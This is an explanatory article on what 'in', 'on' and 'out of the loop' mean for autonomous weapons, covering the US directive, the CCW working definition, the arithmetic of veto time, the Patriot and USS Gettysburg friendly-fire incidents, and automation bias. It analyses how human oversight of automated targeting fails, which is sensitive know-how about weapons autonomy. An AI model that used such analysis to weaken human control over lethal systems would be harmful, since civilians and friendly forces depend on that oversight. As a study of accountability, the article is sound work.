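# Humans in, on and out of the loop: who is responsible when a weapon acts later and far away

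## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" mean?

"In the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's role when a weapon attacks. If a person is in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until that person commands each attack or specified set of attacks. If a person is on the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while the person watches and can stop it. Out of the loop means that after someone switches the weapon on, nobody can intervene, or nobody is expected to. Officers, diplomats and campaigners use the labels mostly in the argument over autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention.

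The same missile battery can be used in all three ways, and only the operator's job changes. Suppose the battery guards an air base and its radar picks up an object coming in fast. The software compares the radar signal with a stored target profile, meaning the sensor pattern that triggers an attack, and classes the object as a hostile missile. If the operator is in the loop, the launcher does nothing until she presses a button for that particular object. If she is on the loop, she sees a countdown and can cancel, but the battery fires by itself if she does nothing. She is out of the loop if the crew switches the battery on and leaves for a shelter with no screen or cancel button, and the battery then fires at whatever fits the profile.

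### Where the words come from

*Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to argue for a ban, gives a widely cited set of definitions. It defines in-the-loop weapons as robots that "can select targets and deliver force only with a human command". On-the-loop weapons can do both while supervised by an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons can do both "without any human input or interaction".

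Taken literally, "out of the loop" describes no weapon, since somebody has to build it, position it and turn it on. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, a history of the loop terms, credit this objection to the strategist T. X. Hammes. The phrase is better read as meaning that human input ends at activation, when a person sets the weapon to select and attack targets. "On the loop" is an unreliable category too. From the start, Human Rights Watch counted an on-the-loop weapon as "fully autonomous" if the supervision was so limited that the person might as well be absent. Even Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons, thought oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

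The vocabulary is much older than this debate and comes from control engineering, where a loop is a circuit in which a system measures its own output and uses the measurement to correct itself, as a thermostat does. Anderson and Fort searched old technical publications and found the early uses concentrated in missile fire control. The first printed "human in the loop" they could find is in a US Naval Research Laboratory report of 1958, and they suspect that engineers were saying it in the 1940s. Those engineers thought of the person as a rather awkward component. Birmingham and Taylor wrote in 1954 that a control system performs best when the behaviour it needs from the man is, mathematically, "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier", and Birmingham wanted machinery to replace him wherever that was feasible. By 1963 Joseph Shea, a manager of the Apollo programme, listed "man out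 of the loop" among the catch phrases of the trade, but nobody in this literature was asking who was responsible for a death.

Soldiers usually mean a different loop, described by John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot and strategist, who broke decision-making into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Marra and McNeil (2013), in *Understanding "the Loop"*, illustrate the cycle with a man who finds a boulder across his path. He looks at it (observe), works out that it is too heavy to push and too tall to climb but that there is a gap on the left (orient), chooses the gap (decide) and walks through (act). Boyd thought that the advantage in a dogfight lies with the pilot who completes the cycle faster and more accurately, and so disrupts the opponent's cycle. Engineers later used the idea to describe machines, and the roboticist Thomas Sheridan's four stages of information processing (acquire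 information, analyse it, select a decision, implement the action) closely match Boyd's.

Marra and McNeil hold that arguments about humans in, on or out of the loop are about Boyd's loop. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, disagrees about the origin in *The End of the Loop* (2026). He points to a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without, before anyone connected the phrase with Boyd. He is right about the history, and the 1958 report shows that the idea is older still. But the two meanings have since merged, as in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* of May 2009, a forecast for unmanned aircraft up to 2047. Its planners expected computers to shrink Boyd's cycle to micro- or nanoseconds. No person can approve anything at that pace, so they wrote that humans would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", "monitoring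 the execution of certain decisions". They wanted those humans to keep the power to override. They also listed the questions that political and military leaders would have to settle before letting a machine make lethal decisions, including "where responsibility for mistakes lies".

The forecast has held up well. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes the same shift, from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, depending on which decisions count as critical.

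### The Pentagon's definitions

The main US policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Its glossary has no entry for "loop". The directive instead sorts weapons by who selects the target.

The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system designed to let operators step in and end an engagement (a single use of force against a single target) before the damage becomes unacceptable. The first version of the directive, from 2012, said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 version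 omits the word "human", but that version defines an operator as "a person", so the change seems to make no difference.

The loop terms correspond roughly to the terms for degrees of autonomy, but the match fails in several places. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous, "on the loop" with supervised autonomous, and "out of the loop" with fully autonomous.

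The directive's use of "autonomous" includes supervised weapons, so an American officer can correctly call Tuesday's battery autonomous even though an operator is sitting in front of a cancel button.

Homing missiles also fit these terms badly. A pilot picks out a particular ship and fires, and the missile's seeker switches on only near the end of the flight and steers toward what it detects. The directive classes such "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous, provided the crew uses tactics that make it as likely as possible that the chosen target is the only one in the seeker's view when it switches on. Human Rights Watch's wording would also put the missile in the loop, since it flew on a human command. Yet there may be nobody who can stop it during the last part of its flight, and people usually describe a weapon that nobody can stop as out of the loop. In this case, "in the loop"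 means that a person chose the target, whether or not anyone can still call off the attack.

The directive is more exact than the loop labels about what choosing a target involves. An operator may select a group, but it has to be a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, not a model of tank. A weapon sent against the column on the north road is semi-autonomous, but the same weapon sent to find and destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because the person has chosen only a target profile and the weapon finds the tank.

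Neither set of terms measures how well the human does their part. Under the directive, software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator and prioritize the selected ones, provided the operator keeps control of the decision to select. An operator who accepts the software's suggestions all day without looking hard at any of them could meet that condition. DiNapoli makes the same complaint about the loop terms, which apply whether the human is "awake or asleep at the switch". The directive separately requires that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this requirement plays no part in the classification.

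Which label fits a weapon depends partly on where the loop begins. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) argues that a weapon that looks unsupervised in flight is an in-the-loop system if the loop includes the pilot's decision to release it. Two labels can also apply to the same operation. Colonel Brandon Baker, the US Air Force's director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he wanted to put the man "on the loop", meaning one pilot in charge of a fleet of small drones that mostly fly themselves, with a human still deciding on airstrikes. That pilot would be on the loop for flying but in the loop for airstrikes. The labels are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out, and the American terms may change too, since President Trump ordered a rewrite of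 the directive in June 2026.

### The steps of an attack

The steps of an attack, listed below, follow Boyd's cycle fairly closely. Finding a target is observing, identifying it is orienting, selecting and approving it are deciding, and firing is acting. Assessment starts the next cycle.

| Step | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find: detect and track an object | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
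| Identify: work out what it is | Person or machine | Machine, though a person may spot an error | Machine |
| Select: settle on it as the target | Person, often from the machine's suggestions | Machine | Machine |
| Approve: give the go-ahead | Person | Nobody has to; a person may veto | Nobody, after activation |
| Fire | Machine, on command | Machine, unless a person stops it | Machine |
| Assess: see what the shot hit and whether to fire again | Person or machine | Person, if there is time before the next shot | Person, afterwards, if anyone |

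The definitions settle only the two middle rows, select and approve. Monday's operator may know nothing about the object except the word "hostile" on her screen, and if the software has misidentified it, her approval doesn't correct the mistake. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further, arguing that software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, whatever drone or missile delivers the explosive.

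The table's out-of-the-loop column shows no person until the shooting is over, which is a little misleading because the table leaves out what people did beforehand. Someone chose the weapon, its target profile, the place and the length of time, and someone switched it on. People openly disagree about whether those choices amount to being in the loop. DiNapoli presents two views. James Baker, a former US judge, holds that a human is always in the loop in some manner, because a human writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, regards a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. They agree about what the person did but differ over whether an earlier, general decision counts as a decision about a particular attack.

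### The duties, and who answers for breaking them

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, places three main duties on people who attack. Distinction means that they may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions means that, before and during an attack, they must check the target as far as is feasible, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

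Proportionality and precautions depend on what somebody knows or expects at a particular moment. On Monday the object is already on the radar at that moment, but on Wednesday the crew has to make the judgement at activation, about objects that have not yet appeared. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that no robot could make this kind of judgement. Its example was telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, which requires some understanding of the person's intentions.

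Suppose now that the object was an airliner. People will ask who is responsible, and they may mean responsibility, accountability or liability. Responsibility means having to answer for what happened. Accountability means being made to answer, for example before a court martial or a public inquiry. Liability means owing a penalty or compensation as a result. These often occur separately. A state can pay the victims' families while no officer faces a hearing, and an officer can be clearly responsible for a disaster that nobody investigates.

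On Monday the operator ordered the shot, and on Tuesday the operator let it happen, perhaps with a few seconds to think. By the time the battery fired on Wednesday, the operator's last decision about it was hours old. The operator had made that decision some miles away, about a stretch of sky and a radar signature, with no aircraft in view. The Department of Defense directive still makes the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon responsible for acting with appropriate care and within the law of war. Human Rights Watch doubted that this would work for a fully autonomous weapon. It thought it difficult and arguably unfair to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable, and noted that nobody can punish the robot. The two positions differ on whether moving the human decision earlier and further away also moves the responsibility to somebody else or removes it from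 everyone.

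## Which category does a given weapon fall into?

The three labels work well for weapons at the extremes but badly for those in between. The table lists seven weapons, starting with the one that leaves the most to a person when it is fired. One is a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into.

| Weapon | What the person decides | When | Engagements covered | Can a person veto afterwards? | Label |
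|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | To fire at this target | At the moment of firing | One | The pilot can hold fire until release | In |
| Radar-guided air-to-air missile | To fire at this aircraft | At launch | One | No, once the missile is homing by itself | In for the launch, out for the homing |
| Drone that finishes its attack after losing its signal | To attack this target | Before the signal drops | One | Yes while the link lasts, then no | In, then out |
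| Ship's close-in defence gun, automatic mode | To switch automatic mode on | Before a threat appears, or as it approaches | Every object that fits the target profile while the mode is on | Yes, within seconds | On |
| Sentry gun with an off switch | Where to put it and when to switch it on | Minutes to weeks beforehand | Any number, until someone switches it off or the ammunition runs out | Only if someone is watching | On or out |
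| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Where to search and which radar signals count | At launch | One per munition, against a radar nobody has picked | No | Out |
| Landmine | Where to lay it | Days to years beforehand | One per mine | No, short of clearing it | Out |

A remotely piloted drone is easy to classify. The pilot may be on another continent, but she can see the truck she is targeting, and the drone strikes it only if she fires. With an autonomous weapon, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains, the user may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. A soldier laying a mine is in the same position, so *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (Al Qubaisi, 2025) counts mines among autonomous weapons, although they already have separate treaty rules.

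The best-known close-in gun is the Phalanx, which entered service with the US Navy in 1980. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, lists what it does with no operator input during the cycle: it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target. A sailor at the console can in principle stop it, but may not be able to do so in time. The crew can also change the mode. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* makes this point about the C-RAM, a land-based gun that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Such a weapon can meet several of the Pentagon's definitions, so its category depends on the mode the crew has set.

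The sentry gun is harder to classify. *Warfare* (2026), a reference-book entry on autonomous weapons, describes a commander who can turn on, and later turn off, a gun that shoots at anything moving in a given place. The entry puts the commander out of the loop despite the off switch, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself. It classifies the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defences the same way, because a human's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". It also concedes that on and out of the loop differ only in degree. That seems right, which makes the firm classification seem too quick. A soldier watching the gun's camera feed with a hand near the switch has a veto, but there is none if the switch for the same gun is in a locked hut ten kilometres away.

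### Which loop?

The air-to-air missile has two labels in the table because its category changes partway through its flight. With the AMRAAM, an American missile in service since 1991, the pilot detects an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of sky, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft again and calculates how to hit it.

*What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a training card produced in collaboration with Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, says that whether this missile has a human in the loop "depends entirely upon where we draw the loop". The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch and out of it for the final homing. Both descriptions are correct, and anyone who hears only one will misjudge how much control the pilot had.

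Governments make promises in these or similar terms. British policy is that human control of the country's weapons will be "an absolute guarantee" of oversight and accountability. A government can keep such a promise fairly easily if it gets to decide where that control starts and finishes.

A drone that loses its signal is harder to classify. Armies want drones that can continue an attack after jamming cuts the link to the operator. A former Pentagon official wrote in War on the Rocks that the war between Russia and Ukraine had shown the need for AI-enabled weapons, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. Suppose an operator marks a vehicle on the screen and the link fails when the drone is half a kilometre away. The onboard software keeps the vehicle in the centre of the picture and steers the drone into it. This is much like the AMRAAM, because a person picked the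 target and the machine did the steering.

Now suppose the vehicle disappears behind a barn, and the software locks on to the next vehicle that looks similar. A manufacturer could say that both drones "finish the attack after losing the signal". The table's label, "in, then out", also fits both, although a person chose the target in one case and the software chose it in the other.

### Who identifies, selects and engages?

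Many lawyers and officials classify a weapon by whether a person or the machine identifies, selects and engages the target, rather than by the loop terms. The Pentagon's directive does this, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a weapon's technical sophistication plays little part in the directive's definitions. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls this kind of definition the predominant view and points out that it is broad enough to include mundane systems that have existed for decades. By this test, a naval gun from 1980 that selects and fires at targets by itself is an autonomous weapon, but a drone that uses machine learning and waits for a person to press a button before firing is not.

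The functional test is hard to apply because people and machines share the functions. Sari shows this by following a target through NATO's procedure. Political guidance first sets the kinds of target commanders may consider. Staff then find and characterise candidates and check the intelligence, and someone has to validate each candidate as a lawful objective. Commanders prioritise the validated targets. Just before firing, the crew confirms that the object in front of them is the target on the list. Selection is this whole process of narrowing down, and an autonomous weapon takes over only the last part.

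In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari examines two Israeli weapons. A crew can launch the Harpy, a radar-hunting loitering munition, into an area without knowing where any radar is. It orbits, listens for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile signals and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. People have decided beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, compiled the library and set how close a match must be. The SPICE-250, made by Rafael, has a mode in which it learns what a type of target looks like and compares that with its camera images. Humans and the machine divide the decisions in the same way, but the machine's share is larger because it has to infer what an object is from its appearance.

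So the answer to "who identified the target?" is "both" for each weapon. The diplomats drafting an international definition also had trouble with this question. They dropped the word "identify" in May 2025 and put it back that December, but by Sari's account they did not settle what selecting a target consists of.

Sari would draw the line at the choice of the particular object to hit. He points out that a commander can decide that rocket launchers are fair targets without knowing whether the thing a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. This looks like the best place for the line, because it separates the AMRAAM, whose pilot chose a particular aircraft, from the Harpy, whose crew did not choose a particular radar. It also separates the drone that follows the marked vehicle from the one that finds another vehicle on its own.

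### Acts that start an attack and acts that correct it

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a different fix, meant for AI systems in general. It classifies the human role by what happens if the person does nothing, rather than by a position in or on a loop. If the process then produces no result, the human act is constitutive and the person is in the loop, like a gate. If the system goes ahead anyway, but the person could have stopped it or changed the result, the act is corrective and the person is on the loop, like a switch.

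Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with a well-known scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Although these levels are adjacent, Baum and Laux argue that the human's causal role changes in kind between them, because silence stops the action at level 5 and lets it through at level 6. This is compatible with the claim in *Warfare* that the difference is one of degree, since that entry compares on the loop with out of it. The change from in to on the loop is sharp, but the change from on to out is gradual, as the time for a veto shrinks until it is too short to use.

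Baum and Laux also divide corrective acts by when they happen, and this division fits weapons fairly well. The sailor at the Phalanx console corrects in real time. An officer who reads the sentry gun's log each morning and narrows its field of fire corrects afterwards, which may prevent later mistakes but can't undo earlier ones. Staff who remove a signal from the Harpy's library before the next launch correct in advance. Baum and Laux require that people be able to revise such advance limits in light of experience. They treat a choice that nobody can revisit as ordinary design, so by their standard a buried mine has nobody on its loop.

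Even a bored officer who approves every strike counts as a gate under this scheme. Baum and Laux accept this, and say that information, ability and authority are further requirements that a causal description cannot establish.

Their proposal does not solve the "which loop?" problem either, as they acknowledge, because the category still depends on which decision process one picks. In their example, a car asks the driver before changing lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, so the same driver has a different role in each process. Likewise, the AMRAAM pilot is a gate for the attack as a whole but has no role in the homing. The soldier who lays a mine is also a gate if the process begins with the laying, since without the soldier nothing would explode. Any weapon has a human gate if one starts the process early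 enough. The advantage of the proposal is that anyone who uses its terms this way has to name the process first, which people who talk about loops seldom do.

### The expert group's characterisation

Governments discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that international forums still had no agreed definition of them. On 4 September the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the expert group) adopted a working definition by consensus, in paragraph 25 of its final report.

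InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, summarises the draft definition as one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and engage a target with force, without human intervention. This is again the functional approach. Another clause treats "lethal" in terms of the weapon's effects. New Zealand's delegate understood the draft to mean that a weapon is still covered even if a particular use destroys an object and kills nobody.

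The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read an explanation into the record a few hours before the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows in the paragraph, including the manner of engagement. A weapon's design purpose and primary function make no difference. The group had considered proposals based on those criteria and had not adopted them. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, depends on what the weapon is *intended* to engage.

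Paragraph 25 excludes weapons that attack a specific target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have picked. The chair explained that the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example a particular formation they have identified. If people have set only a category, and the system works out which objects within it to attack, the weapon still falls within the characterisation. Bangladesh had preferred "group of specific targets", fearing that a "specific group" might let a machine choose individual targets from a broader class. The chair kept his wording and addressed the concern through the recorded explanation.

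A crew launches a Harpy to circle over a stretch of coast and attack any radar that matches its signal library. No one has located a radar beforehand. The munition detects one, selects it and dives with nobody involved. Because the crew determined a class of targets, the weapon falls under paragraph 25, even if every radar in the library is a lawful target.

An anti-tank missile that will not launch until the gunner has locked its seeker on to one particular tank is not an autonomous weapon. After launch it steers itself and no one can stop it, but the gunner chose the target and the missile can't look for another.

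Weapons that can work either way are harder to place. A bomb might have one mode for hitting a bunker the crew has chosen and another for hunting rocket launchers. Under the chair's reading, a weapon's capability decides its category, so the bomb would seem to be inside the category even when the crew uses it against the bunker. A state could reply that the exclusion covers that attack because people picked the target. The signal-loss drone that can move on to a new vehicle raises the same dispute. A landmine is doubtful for another reason, since a pressure plate reacts to weight and hardly "identifies" anything.

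It is unclear how much the explanation will settle. Türkiye's delegate, speaking straight after the chair, described paragraph 25 as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had responded more favourably to the July draft, calling it "a workable and principled definition" in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

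### How much one decision covers

The loop labels are still a quick way to tell whether a weapon will fire if the people at the controls do nothing. If it will, a commander who wants a working veto has to post someone alert at the console with the authority to stop it. After a bad strike, the label also suggests whether investigators should start with the person who gave the command, the person who was watching, or the person who switched the weapon on.

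But the labels don't show how much a single decision covers. A close-in gun is on the loop whether its crew puts it in automatic mode for the two minutes of a missile attack or leaves it there for a week in a busy strait. The Harpy and the landmine are both out of the loop, but the Harpy will probably strike or run out of fuel the same day, while the mine may still be in the ground after the war ends.

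The functional test also leaves out duration, area and the number of possible targets. A weapon that searches one valley for ten minutes falls into the same category as one that searches a province all day, because both select their own targets. In a final-session debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland's delegate said that the longer a system operates in space and time, the more the operator's assessment of the target degrades. Ireland therefore objected to the exclusion for human-picked targets, which it thought would let problematic systems slip through, and backed a Brazilian proposal to tie the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack.

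The kind of target affects how quickly the assessment becomes outdated. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and has gone back to carrying ordinary passengers by the time the weapon strikes. It wanted the group to limit these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because these are much less likely to have become protected civilian objects by the time of the strike.

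## Can a person on the loop stop a wrong attack in time?

A person on the loop can stop a wrong attack only between the moment the system marks something as a target and the moment it fires. Against a missile, simple arithmetic gives the upper limit on that interval. Divide the distance at which the radar detects the missile by the missile's speed, and you have the time until impact. Subtract the seconds the system needs to track and intercept it, and share the rest among all the threats arriving together:

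time for each threat = (range ÷ speed − system time) ÷ number of threats

Suppose a ship's radar detects missiles 18 kilometres away, the system needs 10 seconds, and one sailor has the cancel button. The figures are illustrative.

| Missile speed | Time to impact | Left after the system's 10 seconds | For each of two missiles | For each of four missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres per second | 60 seconds | 50 seconds | 25 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
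| 900 metres per second | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Tripling the speed cuts the sailor's time to a fifth, because the system still takes its ten seconds however fast the missile flies.

The true figure could be slightly higher or much lower. Missiles rarely arrive at the same instant, and a second sailor could handle half of them. But a gun in automatic mode may fire as soon as an object fits its target profile, long before the last safe moment. Engineers could build in a delay, but that would reduce the chance of a second shot if the first one misses.

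*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a master's project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, does the same calculation with published figures for real weapons. A Chinese DF-17 hypersonic missile takes about 12 minutes to fly its full range of 2,500 kilometres, but defenders have far less time because they can't respond until their radar detects it. If a Navy Aegis radar detects the DF-17 at 310 kilometres, they have a minute and a half. Two Army radars with ranges of 10 and 20 kilometres left so little time, often well under a minute, that the team dropped them from the study.

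The team then spread the available time evenly over 17 steps, from collecting data to authorising a second shot. The DF-17 case allows ninety seconds, or about five per step, and they assumed that the computer makes every decision. For a slower case, with almost ten minutes available, they rated each step by the risk of automating it. The two riskiest were choosing how to attack and checking whether friendly forces were close to the target, which protects friendly aircraft. They left both to a person, although the computer does both in the DF-17 case.

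### What a useful veto needs

Besides time, a person on the loop needs notice that the system is about to attack, and information from a source other than the sensor and software that may have made the mistake. They also need the authority to cancel without asking a superior, and a working link to carry the order to the weapon. If any of these is missing, a cancel button is of little use.

In missile defence, the first problem is usually that the operator has too little time, especially when several missiles arrive together. On a long patrol there may be plenty of time, and the first problem is that the operator doesn't notice a wrong attack, because nobody can concentrate on an uneventful screen for weeks. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes a US general who asked how to have a crew alert at the right moment when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute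 of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air defence for more than 35 years, considers it unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance from people who monitor automated systems. He adds that such operators are slower to notice that something is wrong and then slower to take back control.

When the enemy jams the link, an operator who is alert, well informed and entitled to cancel an attack cannot do so, because the command never reaches the weapon. What happens next depends on how somebody set the weapon beforehand. If it breaks off when the signal drops, the person keeps control, but the enemy can defeat the weapon with a jammer. If it carries on, the enemy can choose when the operator loses the veto. Armies that buy drones able to finish an attack alone have accepted losing the veto so that jamming won't stop the attack.

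### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Patriot, a US Army surface-to-air missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the first two weeks of the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode the operator can abort the missile in flight. According to Hawley, the engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is much more crowded and mistaken identity is far more likely.

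On 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the software recognised such missiles by their flight profile and by the absence of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Because the criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, they were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could also have queried the aircraft in an unencrypted code that all coalition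 aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes.

The crew saw the symbol for an incoming missile and had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had little idea of what else was in the air. (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, but the term refers to the battery working on its own, not to autonomous weapons.) They launched. The inquiry found that if they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

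A minute is nearly five times as long as the sailor has with four slow missiles in the air. The crew's problem was that almost everything they knew came from the system that had made the error. By the British account, they also launched the missile themselves, so they were in the loop for that shot, but this did not prevent the wrong attack.

After that, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but would not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready", which was supposed to give people a second look. On 2 April, in Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference made the system report a false ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher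 fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to his carrier.

The official summary came out 20 months later. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all took the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each report made the others "increasingly confident". Their agreement was weaker confirmation than it seems, because two batteries of the same type can make the same mistake for the same reason. The Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. An NBC story on the same summary, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, reported that it ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's version better. If Hawley is right, the standby rule had put a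 human decision back into the process, but the man who made it did not know that he was giving the command to fire.

Nobody was punished for either loss, though the inquiries disagreed about the causes. US Central Command attributed the Tornado's loss to the failed IFF. It found no negligence by the crew and charged or disciplined no one, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side, including the classification criteria and the way the Army had trained its crews. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided that no disciplinary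 action was warranted.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot did its main job well, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and probably destroying them all. The system was largely automatic, and its operators were trained to trust the software. This suited heavy missile attacks, but in that war the nine missiles came amid some 41,000 coalition flights.

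Because friendly flights so far outnumbered missiles, even a very low error rate could make many of the alarms false. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, that makes about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms are wrong. A crew that has learnt that the system is almost never wrong will then trust its alarms far more than it should. By Hawley's count, two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft.

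The Air Force responded by barring the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved the specific shot. That fixed the original problem, but a ballistic missile often arrives before approval can be given. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took the Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at.

Some of the same failures occurred on a warship two decades later. One night in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was guarding an American carrier in the Red Sea when its crew mistook two F/A-18s coming in to land for anti-ship missiles from Yemen's Houthi forces and fired at them. The crew of one jet ejected before the first missile struck. The second missile passed a plane length or two behind the other jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF system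 had been failing on and off during the deployment and that sailors on watch did not know it was down that night. The ship's data link to other units had also been dropping out.

The Gettysburg's captain decided to shoot, so this was a human error in a system that needed a human decision to fire. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos how the Navy shot down its own jet* (2025) reports that a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", and that for almost five minutes the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire. This is a problem for anyone who relies on vetoes. Both missiles left the ship within about a minute, so a normal reaction would have been too late to stop them, but a lack of time does not explain the rest of the delay.

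### How readily people defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Army had trained the Patriot crews to trust the system, so their behaviour doesn't show how far people defer to a machine when nobody has told them to, which experimenters have tried to measure.

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that computer aids for military decisions are particularly prone to this kind of ethical problem. Her own experiments support this, though less strongly than people sometimes suggest. She and a colleague tested a simple mock-up of an aid for the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile, which controllers can send to a new target in flight. The test revealed a potential for automation bias, and higher levels of automation did not necessarily improve controllers' performance.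 In a simulation where one operator ran several drones, people's strategies changed little as the computer gave more help, at least while the workload was low. A related study of Tomahawk strike planning found that people under time pressure used the automation significantly more often, but it found no significant change in how they solved the problem. All of these were planning and retargeting tasks in which participants faced no incoming missile, and the pressure on a real air-defence crew is presumably greater.

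Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied a situation closer to the decision to kill. Participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, then heard a robot's opinion and could change their answers. The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement carried no information. Participants still usually reversed themselves when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially. They were volunteers with no military training and nothing at stake, which probably exaggerates the effect, but the result shows that leaving the final decision to a person offers little protection when the machine gives its opinion beforehand.

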